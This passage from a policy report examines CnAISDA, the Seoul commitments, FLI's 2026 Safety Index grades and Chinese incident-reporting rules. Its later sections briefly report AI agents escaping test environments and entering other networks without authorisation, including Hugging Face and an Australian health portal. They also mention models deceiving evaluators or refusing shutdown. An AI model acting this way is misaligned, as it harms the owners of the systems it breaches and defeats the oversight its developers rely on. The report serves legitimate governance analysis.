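CAICT has a clearer public mandate for international contact than the FMF does. It has said it will pursue international cooperation on AI governance, it belongs to CnAISDA, and it is an obvious contact for foreign organisations. The seventh commitment also encourages companies to share experience abroad. But neither the commitments nor the Framework authorises CAICT to send a company's unpublished findings to a foreign body, or indicates whose consent it would need. American restrictions on some signatories, including Huawei, would complicate any reply. For now, the FMF could tell Yu's staff about a dangerous flaw and they could warn 22 companies, but they would have no agreed procedure for doing so and no clear authority to send back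 what those companies found.

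## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. It launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It says its role is to represent China in dealings with those institutes, so foreign contact is its main purpose, whereas for the AI Industry Alliance it is secondary. But CnAISDA has no known staff or budget of its own, and none of its known members is a commercial AI company.

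The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and "network" describes the arrangement better than "association" does. The fullest account is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They point out that safety comes first in the English name and development in the Chinese one, perhaps to suit different audiences. But one of the organisers' English reports, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), also put development first, so the founders may simply not have settled on a translation.

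### How it came about

The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, which a Chinese delegation attended. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of Chinese experts with good contacts abroad and in government then began to want an institute of their own. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference publicly welcomed the idea. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision, without specifying which risks it meant.

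Several groups then seemed to be competing for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official launch came five months later. The government joined existing institutions together, so it didn't have to choose one of them.

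Two of the eight members are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutions: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two are CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another think tank under MIIT. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that a safety institute in Beijing and a similarly named group in Shanghai, both founded in 2024, are not members. Zeng, who founded and directs the Beijing institute, is close to CnAISDA even though the institute is not a member.

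Four people stand out in the account of how the network formed. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, gives it scientific standing. He told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" by a more powerful new species if they did nothing. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council (China's cabinet) and chaired the Paris launch. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the network's most prominent public advocate, although its website did not list her. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

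These people were worried about catastrophic risks well before a safety institute was useful to China. This is a reason to think their concern is sincere, but it doesn't explain why the government supported them.

### Backing, staff and legal status

Fu wrote at the launch that the network had government support, but no official confirmed it until July 2025. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then told a Shanghai audience that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the commission might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance is consistent with that, but he didn't identify a sponsoring department in his reported remarks.

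Several agencies share responsibility for AI in China, including MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration. So a foreign institute that gives CnAISDA information can't be sure which of them will receive it, or whether any will act on it.

In June 2025, Singer and two colleagues found that CnAISDA had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and that October they wrote in AI Frontiers that it still had no staff of its own. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA uses Tsinghua's telephone number and address. At the launch, its website named ten experts without giving their roles and did not name a director.

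It is unclear whether CnAISDA is a legal person. Public descriptions call it an organisation, an association or a network, and none says that it has registered as a legal entity. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office, though all of its members are subject to state supervision. If it isn't a legal person, it can't sign a confidentiality agreement in its own name. Tsinghua or another member would have to sign, and it is doubtful whether that signature would bind the other seven.

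The association doesn't appear to have its own testing facilities either. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey published by the American think tank IAPS before the launch, had already described most of the institutions that became members. The launch gave them a common name to use abroad, but there is little evidence that it added capacity.

### Who does what

Of the association's members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI do most of the testing. Singer and colleagues write that these tests check for problems ranging from output that harms China's national image to the ability to advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

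The Shanghai laboratory is probably the most capable of the three. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society after the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, argues that building models gives an evaluator skills it can't easily get from outside, such as knowing how safety training changes a model's other abilities. Building models also creates a conflict of interest, because the laboratory would be judging its competitors. Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to see models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release.

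The lack of that power matters less in China than it would in the United States, because the laboratory can test any open-weight model after release without the developer's permission. But it can't find a dangerous capability in time to stop the release.

Tsinghua does much of the policy work. Xue's institute makes recommendations on Chinese AI governance and works on international standards for evaluation, while CAICT contributes to national standards. In Triolo's view, institutions in Shanghai build the tools for testing models, and those in Beijing decide which risks to test for and why. He includes Zeng's Beijing institute, which is not a CnAISDA member, in the second group.

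Tsinghua also supplies most of the people who represent the network abroad. They include Xue, Yao and Fu, whose Center for International Security and Strategy has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

CCID is an unusual member of the network because it has done little international work on AI. It does, however, coordinate more than twenty other organisations, including China's semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among the many safety specialists. CCID also says it provides testing services for the military industry, which an American company would have to consider before sending anything sensitive to the whole network.

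### Meetings and technical results

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. More than 60 experts took part in its Paris launch, and the Institute for AI International Governance says representatives of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and other organisations joined the discussions. The institute does not say who represented the FMF or whether they spoke privately with CnAISDA.

The organisers also presented a document with six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. One calls for more "information sharing" among research institutions, companies and governments, and the Chinese version makes clear that this means sharing across borders. The proposal covers information about safety standards, regulation and research, but doesn't mention incidents or flaws in particular models.

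Another proposal comes closer to an exchange of incident findings. The English version calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version doesn't mention thresholds and calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems. Experts can agree on thresholds at a conference, but warnings need a sender and a recipient, and the document doesn't specify who would fill either role.

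At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first main session in the conference's history to focus on AI safety. Speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI. The session's most concrete result was the revised company commitments. CAICT had launched the original commitments before CnAISDA existed, so the network gave more prominence to work that was already under way.

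CnAISDA's best-documented event of 2026 was a smaller one, a closed-door evening workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure held on 18 July, again during the Shanghai conference. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

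The workshop had more technical content than the Paris launch. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. But these were individual members' projects, and the institute's report includes no joint project or agreed result.

There is no public record of CnAISDA producing a test or research paper in its own name, or of joint testing between it and a foreign institute. Among its members, BAAI has collaborated with Singapore on red-teaming, and the Shanghai laboratory used software from Britain's institute in its 2025 risk evaluations, but neither needed CnAISDA to do so. The network may have introduced people who later worked together, which would leave little public trace.

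### What Beijing wants from it

Observers mostly agree on these facts but disagree about what they mean. Days before the launch, DigiChina interpreted CnAISDA as a way for China to join international discussions on AI safety. China had been absent from the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024, apparently in part because it had no institute to send. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, also treated the new body as China's response to the American and British institutes.

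Much of the evidence supports this. The website was only in English, the launch was in Paris, and the founders described the network's job as representing China. The dates fit slightly less well, because Chinese experts were discussing an institute in June 2024 and Zeng showed his slide in September, both before the November meeting. But other governments had agreed in May 2024 to build a network without China, and Chinese experts presumably noticed.

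Singer and colleagues accept that Beijing's backing probably comes mainly from wanting to join global discussions. But they also see an opportunity, because the network gives people who fear catastrophic risks a recognised position from which to influence domestic policy. In June 2025 they proposed the coming Shanghai conference as an early test of that influence. The conference produced the plenary and the revised commitments, but they could point to no new duties for developers. By October they had written in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world.

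Since then, official language has changed considerably. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it is a selection of encouraging statements. But other evidence also suggests a change. In September, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the Chinese AI regulator flagged loss of control and risks involving AI and biology, and a national standards committee released a new AI safety framework.

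It is hard to say how much of this is due to CnAISDA. Some of the same people are involved. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai laboratory, chairs a standards working group that first met in March 2026, and that Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. CnAISDA's website has featured both men. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Singer and colleagues expected this sort of influence, since they thought the network would matter mainly by strengthening its members. But Zhou runs a major state-backed laboratory and Wei works for a ministry's think tank, so they might well have been given these positions without CnAISDA.

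Triolo's reading for the Asia Society is more favourable. He thinks foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was, because Beijing often governs important technologies through several overlapping bodies. On this view, CnAISDA's lack of staff is not a failure, because its members and the organisations around it do the work. This fairly corrects anyone who looks only for a Chinese copy of the British institute, but it doesn't answer the question of authority. Triolo himself says that China has yet to turn these strengths into a trusted, independent capacity for testing frontier models.

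The China Media Project takes a more sceptical view, stressing the Party's hold over scientists and companies, and little in CnAISDA's record contradicts it. The network's members have spoken freely about extinction and loss of control, both in public and in front of officials, but the network is not known to have opposed a Chinese company's release or criticised a government decision.

The strongest evidence about Beijing's motives is probably what it has and hasn't funded. To supervise AI developers, CnAISDA would need staff and access to unreleased models. It has had roughly a website, a few respected professors and an annual meeting, which would be enough if Beijing mainly wanted to take part in discussions of AI safety. Beijing is evidently willing to build a formal institution when it considers the purpose important enough. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World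 AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that focuses on training and infrastructure for developing countries.

The Chinese government may take frontier risks more seriously than it did in early 2025 and still prefer to deal with them through its regulator and standards committees, leaving CnAISDA to handle foreign contacts. The seat-at-the-table reading therefore describes the network fairly well, though the more hopeful account has proved more accurate for the people in it.

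### Closer to a safety institute than to the FMF

CnAISDA's closest Western equivalents are the AI safety institutes, particularly those of Canada, France and India, which also link existing organisations. Like them, and unlike the FMF, it is led by researchers and has some government backing. A meeting between CnAISDA and the FMF would bring together people who study models and people who make them.

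Even the comparison with a safety institute is imperfect. The British and American institutes deal directly with developers and test their models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CnAISDA has shown few signs of taking on such work in China.

The Institute for AI International Governance published membership lists in 2025 and 2026, and neither includes a company. Both name the same eight institutions, though their wording allows for other members. The closest to a developer is the Shanghai laboratory, which Triolo describes as a model developer and a commercial operation as well as a research institution. Companies attend the network's events, and graduates of Yao's programme at Tsinghua have joined some of China's leading AI start-ups, so people in the network and in industry have plenty of personal contact.

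Companies also appear to have no obligation to share information with CnAISDA. The companies that signed the safety commitments made their disclosures to CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance. CAICT belongs to CnAISDA, but no published rule requires it to pass on what it learns. So if Alibaba told CAICT about a flaw in confidence, the professors at Tsinghua might never hear about it.

### What it could contribute to an exchange

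Of the five functions, CnAISDA differs most from the FMF in membership. If its members found a flaw in a model they had not built themselves, they would need the AI Industry Alliance's companies to repair it, and CAICT is the only member with an established link to most of those companies.

The scope of its work is more promising. Singer and colleagues note that CnAISDA returned to catastrophic risks when several newer institutes were moving away from them. Its founding document covers terrorist misuse and systems that could threaten human survival, which overlap with the capabilities of concern that FMF members exchange information about. It also covers disinformation and help for developing countries, so a working exchange would have to leave out much of its agenda. Concordia AI reported that the "Global AI Governance Action Plan" issued at the 2025 Shanghai conference called for a worldwide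 framework for sharing threat information, but the plan didn't publicly identify a body to carry it out.

CnAISDA has no known protected channel for sharing sensitive findings. The 2026 workshop was closed to the public, but it was far too large for this purpose, and foreign officials attended. A few specialists could arrange a more private channel, perhaps through Tsinghua. They would still need written rules on who may see a finding, which would take some negotiation because eight institutions are involved.

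CnAISDA offers, if anything, weaker legal protection than the Alliance. It has no regulatory powers, so it can't promise a Chinese company that it won't be penalized for sharing a finding. Americans face a further obstacle because the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025. Contact that involves no trade or transfer of technology is still possible, according to AI Frontiers, but the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and many Americans will prefer to avoid any contact that comes close to them.

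CnAISDA's strongest point appears to be its authority to deal with outsiders. No other Chinese body in this field has so openly claimed the role of speaking to foreign safety institutes, and an official has confirmed that the government supports it. It is less clear whether CnAISDA may also share findings with those institutes. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory discovered that a new Chinese model could give real help with a cyberattack. Xue or Yao would know whom to call in London or Singapore, and would probably get an answer. But before sharing any specifics, they would need to know whether the developer had agreed and which part of the government had to approve, and CnAISDA has published no procedure for finding out.

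## Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments

Three Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and 01.AI, have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have signed them too. The Seoul commitments therefore cover both Chinese and American developers, unlike the AI Industry Alliance's commitments. Signatories promise to "work toward information sharing", but a company can keep that promise by sharing its findings only with its own government.

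### Who signed, and when

Sixteen companies had signed the commitments when the Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes statements of support from Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, and from Chris Meserole of the FMF. Zeng Yi, who later became close to CnAISDA, also welcomed the commitments. He wanted companies and countries to share their experience of assessing risks so that others would not repeat their mistakes, which is more than the signatories had promised.

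More organisations joined on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex reported the same day that they were two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American ones, Nvidia and Magic. MiniMax builds multimodal models and chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models.

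The best-known Chinese developers are missing from the list of signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Tencent was not among the companies added in 2025. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, but investing in a signatory does not commit the investor to its promises.

Chinese companies that did not sign did not necessarily refuse on principle. Singer reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, after realising how much the effort needed them. He adds that the companies may have been interested, but he doesn't name them or give their reasons for not signing.

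One possible reason is that Beijing often prefers to start with a domestic version. Singer gives the example of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks that governments agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. If so, the AI Industry Alliance's commitments of December 2024 could have prepared Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text at the Paris summit two months later. Two Chinese companies did sign there, but fourteen of the alliance's first seventeen signatories did not.

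### What the text asks companies to share

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions information sharing only in the introduction to its eight numbered paragraphs. It appears there in a list of best practices that the companies say they will implement, along with red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The companies promise only "to work toward information sharing", without specifying what they will share, with whom or by when. A signatory could plausibly claim to be doing this if it had done little more than discuss the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, defines three categories of information for its members to exchange.

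Paragraph VII commits companies to being open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.

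Z.ai could therefore satisfy this paragraph by informing only the Chinese government, and OpenAI by informing only the US government. The word "including" leaves room for other recipients, so a company may also share the information with a foreign safety institute or even a competitor, but it doesn't have to. Under other paragraphs, companies should also consider their home governments' evaluations where appropriate, and consult those governments when deciding how much risk is too much.

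This was probably the most that companies from rival countries would sign. They would have been unlikely to sign a text that asked a Chinese developer to give an American agency details of a dangerous capability, or an American developer to give them to a Chinese agency. But under these worldwide commitments, the most sensitive information can stay in each country, and the signatories' governments would have to arrange any exchange among themselves.

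It is also unclear how far paragraph VII covers findings about incidents. The paragraph concerns details of how a company carries out the first six paragraphs, which deal with assessing risks, setting limits and responding when a model exceeds them. A test showing that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would fit easily. A jailbreak that users discover months after release is less clearly covered, though companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life.

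The definition of frontier AI creates another loophole. The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose best model is some way behind the leaders could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to it. The smaller signatories could make this argument most easily. The FMF has since broadened a similar founding definition, but the governments behind the Seoul text have not broadened the definition that AGORA reproduces.

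### The Seoul text and the alliance's commitments

Singer finds identical language in parts of the two texts and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the AI Industry Alliance's. Both include red-teaming, openness about what models can and can't do, and research on risks, but they differ on several points that matter for exchanging findings.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI Industry Alliance commitments, December 2024 |
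|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company defines the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and gives examples | Each company sets "realistic" safety baselines, with no threshold for severe risks |
| Promise not to deploy | In the extreme, no development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risks below the threshold | None |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before release or update, with priority for general abilities and uses such as healthcare and finance |
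| Open-source models | No separate provision | Suitable precautions when releasing a model openly |
| Data security | Protection for proprietary and unreleased model weights | Encryption, restricted access, and protection against leaks and data poisoning |
| Sharing | "Work toward information sharing", with unpublished details for trusted actors | Research findings on frontier risks for the public, but no exchange among signatories |

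The thresholds are the most important difference. A company that decides in advance which capability would be intolerable has a fairly clear point at which it should tell someone. Without a threshold, its staff must judge each result as it comes, often close to a planned release. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

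The alliance's text is better on open-source models, which make up much of what Chinese developers produce. "Deployment" in the Seoul text presumably includes publishing a model's weights, but the text specifies security measures only for weights that remain private. A developer that publishes its weights, such as 01.AI, needs to find any dangerous capability before publication. The alliance at least acknowledges this by promising suitable precautions, although it is vague about what they are.

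Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both texts, so on paper they have accepted red lines as well as detailed duties on data.

### Whether the Chinese signatories have kept their promises

Signatories undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and publication is the clearest test of whether they kept the commitments. Zhipu had almost nine months to write a framework. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list three days before the summit opened, so they could hardly have met the deadline unless they already had a draft.

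Many other signatories were late too. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that studies frontier AI risks, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, when there were twenty signatories. The twelve included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so companies outside the United States were able to comply. Writing in AI Frontiers in October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest called global compliance "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

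Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026. It confirmed this in a Future of Life Institute survey by choosing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The French signatory Mistral had not published one either. The institute does not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, and it is unclear whether they have published anything since the finding of October 2025.

A lack of examples to follow can't be the main reason. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, and used it to assess both Chinese and foreign models. A Chinese company could adapt that document without copying an American one. Z.ai told the institute that it keeps its plan for controlling very advanced AI internal because the field is changing quickly and much about the solutions remains uncertain. That is true, but developers that have published frameworks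 face the same uncertainty and revise their frameworks.

Z.ai's other answers suggest that it has done more than its missing framework implies. It has a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, working mainly on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. It says it can withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours, has held a full emergency drill in the past year, and keeps round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular kinds of risk. It also appears to have a written policy of notifying a regulator, but not the public, if a model exceeds the level of risk Z.ai considers unacceptable. OpenAI told the institute it had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation.

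These are Z.ai's own claims, and outsiders can't check what level of risk would trigger a notice because the company hasn't published its thresholds. If the claims are accurate, Z.ai notifies the authorities but not other developers, which is roughly what paragraph VII allows.

The Chinese signatories are behind on disclosure, but publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will keep the harder promise not to deploy a dangerous model. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text permits companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, but a safety limit that depends on competitors' actions is considerably weaker than most readers of the 2024 announcement would have expected.

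### How the AI Safety Index grades them

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published in July, covers Z.ai, one of the three Chinese signatories, and two large Chinese developers that have not signed. Scores are on the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Seoul commitments | Safety framework |
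|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Signed | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Signed | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Signed | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Signed | Published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Signed | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | Not signed | Not published |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Signed | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | Not signed | Not published |
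| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | Signed | Not published |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text for the same score. Z.ai and DeepSeek each had a D in the previous edition, and Alibaba Cloud's grade is unchanged.

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents, outside test results, news reports and a survey that Z.ai answered but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas.

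Signing the Seoul commitments seems to have made very little difference to companies' scores. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud didn't, but their scores differ by only 0.01. The institute reports that companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. Nationality doesn't explain the ranking well either, since the companies with failing grades are American, Chinese and French. The four highest-ranked companies are the only ones in the index that belong to the FMF or, in Google DeepMind's case, to a member firm. They rank higher partly because they publish more, and much of the index depends on what companies publish.

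The information-sharing grade combines ten indicators, only one of which is mainly about reporting serious incidents to governments, other companies or the public. The others include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), supports regulation, answered the institute's survey and takes part in a G7 reporting scheme. The institute notes that the Chinese companies did not join the scheme because they are not based in a G7 country. Z.ai's D therefore does not measure how much it tells other developers about flaws. For such sharing, the institute lists the FMF agreement for the four leading companies and only legal duties to the authorities for the three Chinese ones.

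A company can also get a low grade because it discloses little, rather than because its practices are poor. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which is the case, and that it has to take companies' official statements as truthful. For Chinese companies, it tries to allow for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and it accepts that these companies may make fewer voluntary promises because their government has different expectations of them. The panel has expertise on China, as Zeng Yi is one of its seven reviewers.

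Some evidence doesn't fit the low grades neatly. Peng Zhang has signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it by June 2026. Zhang's signature is some evidence of his concern about extreme risks, but it doesn't help a safety team learn about a particular flaw any more than the Seoul commitments do.

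### Whether a shared signature creates a contact

The Seoul list has a more suitable membership than either the AI Industry Alliance or CnAISDA because it includes companies that build frontier models in both China and the United States. However, it lacks DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and twenty companies with such different businesses would be a large group for sharing sensitive findings. Signatories promise to assign responsibility for safety internally, but not to tell one another who holds it. The commitments therefore don't put Z.ai's Safety Center in touch with its American counterparts, although it would be a natural contact for them.

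The commitments cover "severe risks" but leave each company to define the term. A published framework would show an American company whether Z.ai treats help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as a severe risk, and at what level. The missing frameworks are therefore a broken promise and also a practical obstacle to exchanging findings, because neither side knows which ones the other would want.

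The commitments set up no channel for private exchange. They don't provide for a secretariat, regular meetings or confidentiality rules, and the British government's page only publishes the text and an updated list of signatories. Because the commitments are voluntary, they also can't exempt anyone from competition or export law. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, which will make American lawyers cautious about any technical contact.

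Paragraph VII comes closest to authorizing companies to share findings with outsiders. Because it doesn't limit trusted actors to governments, a signatory could cite it to justify sending a finding to a foreign developer, if its own country's law allowed this. So far, the known contacts are those Z.ai reports having with government agencies and those the American companies have with one another through the FMF.

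## Incident reporting inside China and the rules on sending findings abroad

Chinese law requires companies to report serious network failures, data breaches and unlawful content within hours. But as of early December 2026, no national rule in force clearly requires developers to report a dangerous capability, or a model resisting control, if they see it only in testing. The authorities may therefore never receive the findings that foreign developers would most want. Much of the public evidence on frontier risks in Chinese models comes from outside evaluators. The rules on sending unpublished findings abroad are strict about software flaws but vague about most other problems with a model.

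### What developers must report

The broadest duty to report incidents comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in September 2025. They took effect on 1 November and apply to Chinese and foreign companies that build or operate networks in China, according to China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025). They also cover companies that provide services through a network, so a company running a chatbot has the same basic duty as an online shop.

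In the English version of the definition in DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025), an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a vulnerability, a defect in hardware or software, or a human factor.

The Measures divide incidents into four grades and require a report for all but the lowest. An incident must be reported if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. The spread of unlawful content can also require a report. Ordinary operators have four hours to report and operators of critical infrastructure have one, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber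 Incident Responsibilities* (2025). Ordinary operators report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes the most serious cases to the national office. Operators of critical infrastructure report to the police and to the authority that supervises their sector.

A second duty applies specifically to AI. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. This could alert the authorities to some serious misuse, such as a customer using a model to plan a cyberattack. However, the Interim Measures don't apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a laboratory's tests of an unreleased model.

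Newer rules have added little on incidents. Rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, require providers to intervene when a user is in danger and to notify a guardian or emergency contact. In April, MIIT and nine other institutions finalised ethics rules that require companies to have a committee review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a further expert review. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes both sets of rules. A committee could learn about a dangerous project early, but its job is to approve research, and it would not inform other developers.

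Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China also found that the latest revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which mentions AI, created no new binding obligations for AI developers. The most relevant guidance is a voluntary document on AI emergency response from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, dated September 2025. It helps companies classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. According to the newsletter, it does not explicitly address frontier risks.

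### Whether loss of control would count

Loss of control would have to be reported if it caused enough damage to a network. Suppose a Chinese company's agent left its test environment and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The second company would have to report the intrusion if the damage reached the required grade. The developer would probably have to report it too if its own systems or data were damaged. Their reports would describe the event as a cybersecurity incident and might not explain why the agent behaved as it did.

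An intrusion could fall outside the four-hour limit if the network's operator doesn't notice it or if the damage is small. Xinhua's *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health insurance data portal in June without authorisation, and that Australian officials said they had not heard from OpenAI until September. In a similar case in China, the developer would know the most about the intrusion, but nothing in the Measures is aimed at developers whose models harm someone else's network.

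If the agent tried the same thing inside a sealed test environment and failed, there would be no harm to report, and the same is true of a test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Such findings give other developers time to act, but the Chinese reporting duties don't clearly cover them. A company may still tell officials voluntarily or under an internal policy, as Z.ai says it would if a model exceeded its limits.

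The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025, does not fill this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it isn't binding, though it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Its approach to incidents dates from the first edition in 2024, which recommended emergency plans, drills and a mechanism for developers and service providers to notify one another of threats. In January 2026, CAICT admitted that no sharing mechanism existed, which suggests that this recommendation had achieved little.

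Version 2.0 introduced a five-level scale for AI risks, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is applied. The scale could help a company decide how carefully to manage a model, but it doesn't set a level at which test results should go to a regulator.

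Framework 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026. Its analysis includes cases in which models deceived evaluators or refused to shut down, according to a Korean opinion column, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026). Guidance for AI agents calls for human approval of risky operations and for withdrawing an agent's credentials when its work ends. Companies have no reporting duty yet, but one could follow, since such frameworks lead to national standards and then to industry rules, according to the column.

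This matters for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September, because Chinese officials can't warn anyone about a finding they haven't received. Even if they receive a finding, they may not pass it on. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that there are no working criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination.

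### What outside evaluators have found

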